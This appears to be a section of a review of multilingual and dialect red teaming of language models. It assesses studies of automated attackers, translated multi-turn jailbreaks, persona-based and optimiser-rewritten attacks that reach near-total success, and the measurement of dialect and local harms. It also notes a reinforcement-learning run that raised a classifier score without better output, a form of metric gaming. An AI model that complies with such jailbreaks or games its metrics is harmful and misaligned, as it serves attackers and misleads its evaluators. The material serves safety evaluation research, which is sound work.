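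By contrast, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes human attackers as often the most effective, especially against defences that change or depend on context. Its human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges and could watch the target agent's reasoning and actions while they worked. Crucible's median user made 18 attempts, and 41% of its users never solved anything. The two studies may disagree simply because the competition's entrants were more motivated and better informed.

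A fair comparison of human and automated red teaming would assign the method at random and give both sides the same number of attempts, the same feedback and comparable incentives. It would still measure only which side is better at reaching a goal that somebody has already set. Programs may well be better at this, and the rest of this section assumes that they are.

### What the 195% figure measures

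Automated search can also cover languages that a testing team doesn't speak. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, built a system called MM-ART that starts a conversation in English, translates each message for the target model, translates the reply back, and continues for five turns. They report up to 195% more safety failures than in standard English testing. The four numbers behind this figure are averages over four target models:

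| Language | Unsafe reply on the first turn | Unsafe reply by the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

The 195% figure compares the fifth turn in Japanese with the first turn in English, so it mixes the effect of language with that of a longer conversation. Japanese had 62% more failures than English on the first turn and 72% more by the fifth. Those differences are still large, but Japanese had the worst results of the six non-English languages. The fifth-turn rates count every conversation with an unsafe reply by that point, so they can't be lower than the first-turn rates.

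The rates also depend on the judge model. They were four to five times lower with Llama Guard 3 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though languages written in non-Latin scripts still did worse than those in Latin script.

MM-ART covers seven harm categories and starts its conversations from English prompts. People wrote some of these prompts, and models that had seen five human examples wrote the others. The better of the two model-written sets led to more unsafe English conversations than the human set (49.6% against 44.7% by the fifth turn), but its prompts were more alike in meaning and wording. Translating any of these prompts into Japanese does not add a harm that a Japanese tester would have thought of. MM-ART's results are therefore good evidence that models handle familiar harms worse in some languages, but little evidence about unfamiliar harms.

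### Gaikwad's argument

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) accepts that automated attackers search better than people, but argues that this does not make people dispensable. Comparing the two on a fixed list of harms, he argues, measures only how thoroughly each searches that list.

A harm taxonomy reflects the people who wrote it. According to Gaikwad, today's benchmarks reflect the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. Interviews with 22 red-teaming researchers in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) offer some support for this. None of them reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One, who was working abroad, had trouble deciding whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's. Most papers reuse an existing taxonomy,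 so the assumptions of a few early teams can spread to many later papers.

The premise also holds for non-Western authors. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at Korean institutions, include "academic elitism" and voice phishing among the harms that *XL-SafetyBench* tests in every country. An American team might well have left out academic elitism.

The next premise is that a test built from a list rarely reveals what the list omits. Gaikwad cites the 195% figure here, but it gives him little support because MM-ART stays within its seven categories. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, and after workshops on AI safety and local norms, 524 participants submitted over 26,000 failures of image generators. Some of the harms, such as ominous symbols and violations of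 religious norms, did not fit existing safety frameworks. In Nigeria, participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft. A test based on a standard list would never have raised the question of whether such a picture is harmful, which outsiders may doubt. However, Rastogi and colleagues compared their collection with one from an open online challenge, so their results don't show whether a program with good local information would have missed the same harms.

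Gaikwad also gives examples from cryptography and drug testing. Academic cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, until a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedure. Drug regulators in the United States kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials from 1977 to 1993, so dosing data came mostly from men. Both examples show that a thorough test can be sound for what it covers and still have a large blind spot. But Gaikwad chose them because the blind spot mattered, so they can't show how common the problem is.

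The last premise is that automated search cannot add a harm that is missing from its list. Suppose an attacking model has unlimited queries and a fixed list on which "discrimination" covers only slurs and explicit refusals to rent. It will eventually find every wording that makes the target model produce one of these. Along the way, the target model will probably also write some rental advertisements that exclude a group through a condition about cooking. The judge model scores these advertisements as harmless, so the attacking model, which learns from the scores, moves on to other prompts.

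If the list covers a share *c* of all harmful outputs, and the search finds a share *s* of those that the list covers, the total share found is

$$\text{share found} = s \cdot c$$

If the list covers 80% of the harm (*c* = 0.8), improving the search from *s* = 0.5 to *s* = 1 doubles the share found, from 40% to 80%. Further queries cannot raise the share above 80%, and the tester cannot determine from the test results whether *c* is 0.8 or 0.99.

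This is close to true by definition if the judge is a simple classifier. It is less certain if the judge is a language model, because the model has to interpret the entry. A model that interprets "discrimination" broadly, and can infer why a landlord might ban certain cooking, could flag the advertisement even though whoever wrote the list never thought of it. Whether a harm is missing therefore depends on the judge model as well as the list.

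Choi and colleagues gave ten leading models requests that broke a local custom or law without saying so. The models recognised the problem in 83.2% of cases when the request was short and direct, but in only 49.9% when the violation was a minor detail of a larger task. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but often failed to apply it unprompted. They were answering users, though, and a judge model told to look for local problems might do better.

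### Gaikwad's probe

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment with 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. He dropped 25 about copyright because they measured fluency instead of safety, and sent the other 75 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled none of the 75 English replies unsafe, but 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%). A one-sided Fisher exact test gave p = 0.0013, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the true rates were equal.

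That test assumes 450 independent trials, but the same 75 requests appear in every language. A request that causes a failure in Swahili may well cause one in Yoruba too, and given the published counts, as few as 10 different requests could have caused all 35 failures. The p-value of 0.0013 is therefore too low.

The same counts allow a better test. English had no failures, so every request that failed in another language changed in the same direction. If language made no difference, each such change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance that all *k* of them went against the other language would be

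$$p = 0.5^{k}$$

Swahili and Bengali had 8 failures each (p ≈ 0.004), Hindi and Yoruba had 7 each (p ≈ 0.008), and Tagalog had 5 (p ≈ 0.03). The difference remains after accounting for the repeated requests, although the evidence in any one language is weaker than the pooled figure suggests.

The labels are a more serious problem, because if the classifier wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless replies in these five languages and none in English, that would produce the whole result. Gaikwad says that no Yoruba speaker has checked the six replies behind the highest Yoruba rate, and that he did not run a second classifier. The classifier could also have missed unsafe replies, since Singhania and colleagues found that a larger version of Llama Guard 3 missed many.

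Machine translation adds more uncertainty. Gaikwad repeated the analysis using only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, and no language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points. Singhania and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same prompts and found differences of less than 5 points on the first turn. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain a large effect, but 5 points is large relative to a rate of 9.3%. The probe also covers only one small model from 2024, and Gaikwad calls it an existence proof.

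The probe's greatest limitation as support for Gaikwad's argument is that all 75 requests were already on a list. It shows, at most, that a model handles listed harms worse in some languages, and a program found this in about two hours on a laptop once a person had told it which languages to try. Gaikwad offers the result as a test of whether failures follow a pattern across languages, and it is reasonable evidence for that, but it doesn't test whether search can find a harm that nobody has listed.

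### Repair after deployment

A developer may not need to foresee every harm, because it can add the ones it missed to the list when users report them. Gaikwad concedes that this works to some extent. He notes that his 9.3% is far below the 79% that researchers reported for GPT-4 in 2023, which is consistent with developers having fixed many failures since then. But the two studies tested different models in different ways, so the drop is weak evidence of that.

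He replies that repair depends on who gets to report harms. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain fewer harms from elsewhere, and faster repair doesn't help with harms that are never recorded. *RiskNet* (2026) describes a dataset of incidents from news in several languages, which should reduce the language problem but can't capture harms that never make the news. A prospective tenant who reads a condition about cooking and doesn't apply has little to tell a journalist, and one who never learns why a landlord turned her down has nothing to report. Repair also comes too late for the people whose complaints prompt it.

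### Attackers with personas

Another possible substitute for local testers is an attacking model that plays a particular person. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added such personas to RainbowPlus, an existing program that rewrites harmful requests to cover different risk categories and attack styles. They started from up to 150 HarmBench requests and attacked six models. Some personas were red-teaming experts with a motive and relevant skills, while others were ordinary users with details such as age, ethnicity, religion and home city.

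| Persona | Mean attack success rate | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Experts invented by a model | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| User: yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Users invented by a model | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The expert personas made attacks more successful. The ordinary-user personas, whose descriptions include details that might carry local knowledge, made little difference to success but sometimes made the wording more varied. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives drive success while its personal circumstances drive variety. The averages fit this explanation, but the study tested only two fixed personas of each type.

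None of this tests whether personas find new kinds of harm. Every attack began as a HarmBench request, and GPT-4o judged the replies by fixed instructions, so an unlisted harm would not have counted. In a separate study, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas and said the resulting attacks went in directions they wouldn't have thought of, which suggests that personas can help people explore. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that automated personas are far from capturing lived experience and can be stereotypical. A model's information about Singapore comes only from text, and telling it to play a Singaporean landlord doesn't add any.

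### Models that read local sources

Giving the attacking model new information is more promising. For *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) collected 9,815 fact-checking articles from the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi. A program grouped the false claims into 501 recurring stories and extracted the people, places and events in each. An attacking model then used this information to write requests for disinformation. For several target models, more than 80% of the attacks succeeded in every combination of language and country.

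The claims also differed by place. When Cuevas and colleagues grouped all the claims together, in 95% of the groups most claims came from a single combination of language and country, so translating American claims into Hindi would have missed most of what circulates in India. A program found this local material without local people writing any attacks, but the method still relied on people to recognise the harm. Local fact-checkers had already identified each claim as false, and an author who knew the language and culture reviewed every attack. "Disinformation" was also on the list of harms from the start.

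Choi and colleagues went further and had a model extend the list itself, which makes their work the strongest evidence against Gaikwad's last premise. They chose five broad categories of harm and ten countries. For each category and country, a model with web search looked up laws, social problems and documented cases, then proposed ten specific harms. A second model checked the proposals, and the process ran up to three times until seven had passed. Two native speakers then ranked these, and the top five went into the test, giving each country 25 harms of its own. South Korea's include fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit, which translating an English list would not have produced.

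Here a model proposed an entry that a standard list lacks. People set the broad categories and made the final choice, as Gaikwad could point out, but the native speakers could choose only from what the models offered, so a model had suggested every country-specific harm in the test.

The study's main text doesn't include a list that local people wrote without seeing the model's, so readers can't tell from it what the model missed. The models' advantage is probably limited mostly to harms that people have written about. A web search should find *jeonse* fraud, which has received a great deal of press coverage in South Korea, as well as a housing law or a well-known scandal. It is much less likely to find a phrase that landlords in one city use to keep out one group, if everyone there understands the phrase and nobody has written about it.

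Similar projects leave even more of the list to people. *AfriGuard* (2026) prompts a model for ten scenarios based on an African country's culture, laws and current events, but supplies the category and subcategory and requires English throughout. In *CuBEs* (2026), a team of agents invents culturally specific situations to test a behaviour the researchers have already chosen.

Gaikwad's argument therefore holds for search with a fixed list, and the evidence so far gives no reason to doubt it there. But it doesn't show that only people can write the list. A team can have one model extend the list from local sources and another search for the harms on it. Whether this works well enough depends on the country and on how much people there write down.

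### What would refute the argument

Gaikwad names three results that would count against his argument, one of which is that the harms English benchmarks miss are spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions. The figures for MM-ART and his own probe suggest that they aren't, although both measure failures on listed harms. The results also don't divide neatly between English and other languages. In tests by Choi and colleagues, attacks succeeded least often in the United States (34.5% on average), but they succeeded less often in Indonesia (38.7%) and Türkiye (39.1%) than in France (43.6%) and Spain (48.3%). Each country had its own attacks, so some of these differences may reflect the attacks instead of the models.

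Another is that incident reporting is not biased by language or access, and that developers repair harms in other languages as quickly as those in English. A multilingual collection such as RiskNet could help check how quickly developers repair harms that reach the news. Checking for bias by access is harder because it requires another way to find harms that nobody reported.

His last premise would be tested best by seeing whether an automated attacker confined to an English-centric list finds local harms outside the West as often as local evaluators do. The models in the study by Choi and colleagues weren't confined in this way, because they were told to extend the list. But a developer who wants to know whether it can do without local testers has no reason to confine the attacker. The more useful experiment would have a group of residents and a model with web search independently list harms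 for the same country. Other residents would then judge every entry without knowing its source.

The overlap between the two lists would even give a rough idea of what both had missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same formula applies here:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \cdot n_2}{m}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of valid harms on the two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. If the model found 40, the residents found 30 and 20 were on both lists, the estimate would be 60. The two lists together would contain 50, which leaves about 10 that neither side found. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, and residents who read the same newspapers as the model would produce too much overlap and too low an estimate. It would be better to ask them what they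 have seen and heard themselves.

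## Authentic dialect: whether models can write it and whether it matters

Testers with a complete list of local harms must still decide how to word the requests. A landlord in Singapore may well type his request in Singlish, and a testing team with no Singaporeans will probably have a language model write the Singlish. Whether that is good enough depends on how well models write dialect and on whether the target model responds differently to authentic dialect than to a model's imitation.

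Whether speakers accept a text as authentic depends on the situation, because people write differently to a friend, a tenant and a chatbot. Suppose a program turns a landlord's harmless opening lines into Singlish and produces: "Please write an advertisement for my spare room lah. The room is available from March lor. The rent is negotiable leh." Every sentence ends with a particle typical of Singlish, but the particles have different meanings. "Lor" usually suggests that something is obvious or can't be helped, which is odd when simply saying when a room is available. A Singaporean in a hurry might type "can help me write ad for my room?", which has no particles but leaves out the subject and some articles. A program that counts particles would rate the first version as more Singlish, although a Singaporean would probably choose the second.

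Correct grammar doesn't make a text authentic either. A sentence can follow a dialect's grammar and still be too formal or old-fashioned for a message to a chatbot. Fluency, or how smoothly a text reads, is also different from authenticity, since good standard English is fluent too. A text can also be inauthentic because it matches an outsider's stereotype of the speaker. For example, if a model writes as a landlord who keeps bringing up chilli crab while describing a spare room, each word may be genuine Singlish, but few landlords would write the message.

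### What Bavarian speakers accepted

Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 1,500 pairs of questions and answers in Bavarian, a German dialect with no standard spelling. They then showed 76 speakers of the dialect ten answers, nine written by the model and one translated by a person. The speakers judged whether each answer contained dialect and whether it was authentic, meaning they would use it in their daily lives. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

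| Answers | Contains dialect | Authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Nine by GPT-4o-mini | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| One human translation | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The model scored much lower on dialect but only 0.4 points lower on authenticity, where the human sentence also scored well below 3. One reason is that Bavarian varies by region, and speakers from the translator's region rated the dialect more highly than others. The authenticity question also mixes language with content. The human sentence meant roughly "I can handle the ducks. Relax.", and some people may have rejected it because they would never say such a thing in any language.

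These averages are weak evidence of the model's typical output, because Winkler and colleagues picked the nine answers to illustrate different faults and levels of quality. They had labelled six of the answers low, two medium and one high, and one of the nine was plain Standard German. The comparison also includes only one human-written sentence. The ratings from 76 readers give a good idea of what people thought of that sentence, but not of how they would rate human-written Bavarian in general.

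Of the individual answers, speakers mostly accepted only one as authentic, and the model wrote it. That answer, "I hab's vergessen" ("I forgot"), differs from colloquial Standard German by one word. Two other answers contained forms that the researchers considered fake Bavarian, yet speakers rated both as containing dialect. Speakers can evidently recognise that a sentence is meant to be dialect without accepting it as their own, and can accept a sentence that contains hardly any dialect.

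The full set of 1,500 pairs has two faults that would matter to a red team. Words for beer, pretzels, meat loaf and traditional restaurants appeared repeatedly in the model's Bavarian and never in the Standard German it wrote from the same prompt. The model also often wrote Standard German instead of dialect. In a sample of 100 pairs, a native speaker classified 70% of the questions and 6% of the answers as Standard German. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few questions in Bavarian. Since most red-teaming inputs are questions or requests, a tester who relied on this model would have sent mostly Standard German.

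Translation programs can miss the dialect in a similar way. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on a safety test that government AI institutes from several countries ran together. Canada's institute wanted prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese, written in traditional characters, and prepared them with a Microsoft translation program. The program frequently confused Cantonese with Mandarin and mixed in simplified characters, so a native speaker had to edit the prompts heavily. A Cantonese speaker can easily tell written Cantonese from Mandarin, but a tester who reads neither would have no reason to suspect a problem.

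### What linguists added

Models write dialect better when people who know the dialect tell them what to change. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites chatbot conversations from standard American English into eight other national varieties, including Indian, Irish, Nigerian and Scottish English.

Earlier systems mostly took their rules from eWAVE, a catalogue of 235 grammatical features that linguists have recorded across 77 varieties of English. The catalogue shows that a feature exists in a variety, but not whether people would type it to a chatbot today. Trans-EnV, a recent system that used it, produced a question in Irish English beginning "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic. eWAVE also leaves out vocabulary and spelling, so Trans-EnV kept the American "linen closet", while DialectLLM changed it to "hot press", the usual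 Irish term.

Oh and colleagues first had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 search the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling, and a third model checked what they found. Linguists who were native speakers then rated how common each feature was. For some dialects, three native speakers from different backgrounds did this instead. The program turned these ratings into probabilities. It always applied features rated 4, applied those rated 3 in 60% of conversations and those rated 2 in 30%, and never applied those rated 1. The British annotator gave "ring" for "call" a 3 because British people say both.

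The linguists' ratings of what users would write matched the catalogue's ratings for only 34% of grammatical features. When the linguists read sample conversations, many still found the changes too extreme or wrong, so the team worked with them to rewrite the instructions. Some of the errors came from guidance that language models had written for earlier systems. One example was meant to show a change of verb tense but also dropped the word "yesterday" by accident, and a model that followed it began deleting expressions of time.

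Native speakers then compared the results with Trans-EnV's in six dialects, with three readers for each. They preferred DialectLLM in about 99% of pairs. This is a large improvement, but the comparison included no human writing, so it doesn't show that speakers would think a native speaker wrote the text. The linguists' work may not account for all of the improvement either, because Trans-EnV relied on GPT-4o-mini, the model that struggled with Bavarian, while Oh and colleagues used stronger models.

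Oh and colleagues also asked the linguists which features a chatbot should use in its own replies. The linguists rejected up to 90% of the catalogued features, depending on the dialect. When native speakers compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that used all the features users might write, they preferred the first kind in about 81% of pairs and the second in about 4%. The same person can therefore accept a construction in a user's message and find it ridiculous in a chatbot's reply. In the rental example, the landlord's request might be authentic in Singlish, while an authentic advertisement would be mostly standard English. A tester who asks a model for "Singlish" without specifying the situation may get the wrong mixture for both.

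### Why automatic dialect scores mislead

Having linguists check the dialect is slow and expensive, so a team will want a program to do it. Such programs usually look for dialect markers, but a model can learn to raise its marker score without writing better dialect.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained three families of open models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. In one version they used reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from a classifier that looks for dialect features, many of them from eWAVE, and the rest came from preserving the meaning. The dialect part of the reward was

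$$\phi = \log\left(1 + \sum_i p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that feature *i* is present.

A reinforcement learning method called GRPO reached the highest automatic score in all three model families. Painter and colleagues also asked human readers to judge one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. When readers chose the most dialectal of three versions trained in different ways, the GRPO version came last in all three varieties. In a direct comparison, readers showed no consistent preference between the GRPO version and one trained only on dialect examples, without reinforcement learning.

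Training on dialect examples helped. Raters found the resulting text more dialectal than a plain model's in 84% of Indian and 87% of Northern British comparisons, excluding ties. For Australian English the figure was 48%, and the raters barely agreed with each other. The study used only two raters per variety and asked them which text was more dialectal, not whether they would write it themselves.

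A separate count found that GRPO's output had the fewest surface markers in two of the three model families, so the score rose without the features it was supposed to measure. The study therefore doesn't show that readers dislike text with too many markers. The formula allows this mismatch. For Indian English, the classifier looks for 38 features. If it gives each one a probability of 0.2, the reward is log 8.6, or about 2.15. If five features are certainly present and the others are certainly absent, the reward is only log 6, or about 1.79. Text that vaguely resembles many features could therefore score higher than text that clearly contains a few. Painter and colleagues blame the catalogue, which linguists built to document features, not to measure how a text strikes readers. The formula and the catalogue could both be responsible.

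Something similar happened in AMIYA, a contest in writing Arabic dialects at the workshop VarDial (2026). Six teams submitted 45 systems, all built on open models. A program scored how well each system produced the requested dialect, and native speakers rated a sample of 100 outputs per dialect from each team's main system. These are the results for Moroccan Arabic:

| Team | Automatic dialect score | Did what the user asked (1 to 3) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
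|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-IDS | 70.1% | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| Maastricht University | 67.9% | 1.97 | 3.37 |
| MBZUAI | 56.9% | 2.04 | 3.20 |
| Aladdin-FTI | 37.8% | 1.78 | 3.15 |

The system with the best dialect score was by far the least fluent. Its team had trained it to prefer outputs that a dialect classifier accepted. The organisers explain that some systems repeated the prompt or strung dialect words together without forming meaningful sentences. However, Maastricht's system did well on both measures, so a high dialect score does not have to come at the expense of fluency.

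The best fluency rating in any of the five dialects was 3.59, for Egyptian, on a scale where 4 means understandable but probably not written by a native writer. These ratings may overstate how well the systems write dialect, because the raters accepted fluent text in either dialect or standard Arabic. MBZUAI's Palestinian system got 3.48 for fluency but a dialect score of only 9.5%, so much of the text the rater found fluent may have been standard Arabic. Only one native speaker rated each dialect, and the raters were among the contest's organisers.

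An automatic score is even less trustworthy if it shares its word list with the generator. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, studied this problem in five Korean dialects. A program inserted dialect forms into standard Korean, and Han trained a model on the result. Another copy of the model learned from real dialect data. Han then measured how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data had provided:

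$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{synthetic} - \text{untrained}}{\text{real} - \text{untrained}}$$

On a score for using forms from the right region, the untrained model got 0.1025, the model trained on synthetic data got 0.6879 and the model trained on real data got 0.5934. By this measure, synthetic data recovered 119% of the gain from real data. It scored higher than real data because the program that inserted dialect forms could insert every form on the scorer's list. When Han instead compared the outputs with sentences that people had written, recovery was 72%.

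Han then withheld a fifth of the dialect forms from the program and scored new models only on those forms. Recovery on a score for how much dialect the text contained fell from 91.8% to 8.1%. The new models were no worse at understanding dialect, identifying the region or producing sentences that resembled human ones. The drop in the score therefore reflected access to the list of forms much more than any general loss of ability. The two training sets shared only about two thirds of their source sentences, so other differences between them could explain part of the drop. Han also collected no human ratings, and comparing output with a single human sentence penalises other good ways of writing the same thing.

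If a red team gives a generator a list of Singlish words and then checks the output for those words, it will find them. This check shows that the generator followed its instructions, but not whether a Singaporean would write the sentence. Using a judge model instead may not solve this, since the best of 17 models tested by Oh and colleagues identified English dialects only about 70% of the time.

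None of these studies reports how native speakers rate the dialect of a frontier model released in 2026. Winkler and colleagues tested a small model from 2024, and VarDial's contest and the study by Painter and colleagues used small open models. Current flagship models may well write better dialect than these results suggest. Better models would not fix the problem with automatic scores, which comes from how people measure dialect.

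### The objection that dialect makes no difference

Testers may not need authentic dialect if a target model fails just as often on an imitation, or if they can break it in standard language. The best evidence for this view comes from *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026).

Xu sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public English collection, to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Xu sent them in English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Shanghainese and classical Chinese, an old written language that nobody uses in conversation. Many linguists call Cantonese and Shanghainese languages, but Xu treats them as dialects. Some requests were plain, and others were rewritten by an optimiser, a program that can keep revising a request if the first attempts fail. The main experiment had 1,800 evaluations. The table pools its results across both models, except for the optimised English figure, which comes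 from a smaller follow-up experiment.

| Form of the request | Attack success rate, plain | Attack success rate, optimised |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.7% | 100% |
| Mandarin | 2.7% | 99.7% |
| Cantonese, Shanghainese or classical Chinese | 3.0% | 100% |

Against both models, every plain version succeeded at most 8% of the time and every optimised version at least 98%. Nearly all of the difference came from the optimiser and almost none from writing in dialect. Xu also tried an optimiser with no references to Chinese culture. It too succeeded every time, and it needed fewer queries on average.

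The success rates near 100% depend on generous scoring. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave each reply up to 100 points for carrying out the request, a keyword check could add 20, and a total of 80 counted as success. Xu later had a second judge model rescore 216 replies, half of them to optimised prompts. Without the keyword points, only about 5% of the 216 counted as successes under GPT-4o's ratings, compared with about 45% under the second judge's. Most of the successes GPT-4o recorded therefore needed the extra points. With those points included, the success rate for optimised prompts was 88.8% under the second judge. Xu also notes that AdvBench tends to produce inflated rates. These problems affect dialect and standard language alike, so they give no reason to think that dialect caused the high success rates.

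Xu's experiment is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need dialect to break one of these models. It is much weaker evidence about how the models respond when a Cantonese speaker types an ordinary harmful request, which is closer to the plain condition.

One reason is that a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote the dialect, and Xu does not report having speakers check it. The Canadian institute used a different program, but its experience shows how easily machine-made Cantonese turns into Mandarin. Xu's plain dialect results look like the plain Mandarin results. This could be because the Cantonese turned into Mandarin, or because authentic Cantonese makes no difference, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Xu recommends working with dialect speakers in future.

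The harms were not local either, since every request came from an English collection and none depended on a phrase that only people in Hong Kong or Shanghai would understand. Dialect could matter most for requests that do depend on such a phrase. For example, a landlord might use a local expression for the tenants he wants to keep out, while a translated request would describe them explicitly.

The judge also read English translations of the replies. Cantonese and Shanghainese replies were translated into Mandarin first, so local hints could be lost in either translation. Xu acknowledges that this may have understated or distorted how bad the replies were.

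Finally, the experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between the plain versions. There were 5 successes out of 300 in English (1.7%) and 9 out of 300 in the dialects (3.0%). If those were the true rates, speakers of the dialects would meet nearly twice as many failures, but a standard calculation suggests that a study would need about 2,000 independent replies in each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

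None of this shows that authentic dialect would have produced more failures, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that refusals learned in English carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The objection refutes the claim that testers need dialect to find any weaknesses at all, but it leaves open whether they need it to find the weaknesses that dialect speakers encounter.

### Finding any failure and finding the failures speakers meet

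An optimised prompt in standard English is enough for what Tan and colleagues call a worst-case test. An average-case test for Singapore has to estimate the failure rate on the messages that people there send:

$$R = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of harmful requests that people write in form *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the target model fails on that form. A program can estimate *f*ᵢ for the forms it writes, but *w*ᵢ has to come from real users or from people who know how those users write.

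Suppose that 30% of harmful requests from Singapore are in standard English, 60% in light Singlish and 10% in heavy Singlish. The target model fails on 4% of the standard English requests, 12% of the light Singlish ones and 3% of the heavy Singlish ones, which it often can't interpret. Its overall failure rate is 0.3 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% + 0.1 × 3%, or 8.7%. Now suppose a generator writes standard English 70% of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did with Bavarian questions, and exaggerates the dialect into heavy Singlish in the rest. A test built from its output would measure a failure rate of 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 3%, or 3.7%. That is less than half the true rate, because the test contains no light Singlish.

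These numbers are invented, and different failure rates could reverse the direction of the error. But the gap in the middle is realistic. The one Bavarian answer that speakers mostly accepted had a single dialect word, and the linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues repeatedly found the machine's changes too extreme. Light dialect may be the most common kind, and a model told to write dialect seems likely to use too much of it or none.

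An accurate overall failure rate doesn't show which requests fail, and these can differ between languages. The Canadian institute compared two open models' replies to its edited Cantonese prompts with their replies in English. Unacceptable replies were about equally common in both languages. But some requests drew an acceptable reply only in English, and about as many drew one only in Cantonese, mostly because the models had really given different answers. The prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property. Vij and colleagues also based their results on a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If the pattern holds, a developer who tests only in English would estimate the overall Cantonese failure rate correctly but leave the failures that occur only in Cantonese unfixed.

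As with training on stored tests, training a model to refuse requests in imitated Singlish may only teach it to recognise the imitation. Han's results somewhat support this worry, because a model trained on four fifths of the dialect forms hardly used the remaining fifth when it wrote. But its understanding of dialect did not suffer, and refusing a request probably depends more on understanding than on writing.

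A direct test would compare authentic and imitated dialect on the same requests, which none of these studies did. Singaporeans would read a plain description of a situation and write the request as they would to a chatbot, and a model would write its own version from the same description. A third version could be the model's text after Singlish speakers had discarded what sounded wrong. RabakBench, a safety test for Singapore, filters machine-written Singlish this way. Other Singaporeans would rate all three versions for authenticity without knowing who wrote them. The target model would answer each version several times, and people who read Singlish would judge the replies without a translation.

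The most important result would be how often the verdict changed between versions of the same request, and in which direction. Running the speakers' version more than once would show how often the verdict changes by chance. If it changed no more than that between versions, a team could reasonably use imitated dialect and have its Singaporean testers read the replies instead of writing the requests.

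## Harms that depend on the place

A team that uses a program to write its requests still needs a person or a program to recognize harmful replies. Some replies are harmful in one country but not in another. The rental advertisement with its condition about cooking is an example of such a "local harm". Testers also use this term for cases that have little in common with the advertisement, and some of these are much easier to test for automatically than others.

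### Kinds of local harm

The easiest case is a universal harm described in local words. If a user asks how to cheat tenants out of a *jeonse* deposit, a reader in Norway may not know the term, but one sentence explaining South Korean lump-sum deposits would show them that the user wants help with theft. Only the recognition of this harm depends on the place, so a model that knows the vocabulary, or can look it up, should recognise it about as well as a resident would.

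Other harms exist only because of a local law. A joke about a king can lead to prison in some countries, and tourists may get arrested for a photograph they could have taken legally at home. To assess these harms, an outsider needs the text of the law and its date, which a program can often find. Deciding what the model should do about the law is harder, since not everything illegal is harmful. A developer may reasonably want a model to warn users about a blasphemy law without refusing to discuss religion.

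Harms that rest on local history or on relations between groups are the hardest to look up. In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the Singaporean government agency IMDA gives an example from a test it ran in late 2024. A participant asked a model for a conversation among three prisoners convicted of different offences and let the model choose the names. The model gave each prisoner a name from the ethnic group that a local stereotype connects with his offence. The wording wasn't abusive, and a reader who couldn't tell a Malay name from a Chinese one would have seen only three men regretting their mistakes.

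One output can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, the condition about cooking gets its meaning from relations between ethnic groups, and it may also break a housing law in some countries.

Cultural errors differ from harms, although many tests count the two together. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The giver will be embarrassed, but nobody loses a room or a job. It is reasonable to count an output as a harm if it wrongs or endangers someone, and as a cultural error if it only gets a custom wrong. Some cases are hard to classify. Thai participants in the Singapore test gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom, applying it to older women, and the model agreed. This is a mistake about the Thai language, but it also demeans older women, and IMDA lists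 it as gender bias.

### A poem whose copyright had expired

The law can also change the correct answer to a test question. In the international joint test, Canada's institute judged replies to its Cantonese prompts with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada as the intended audience. One prompt concerned copying *The Waste Land*, T. S. Eliot's 1922 poem. Vij and colleagues explain that Eliot died in 1965 and his Canadian copyright expired on 1 January 2016, so the prompt no longer tested a malicious use.

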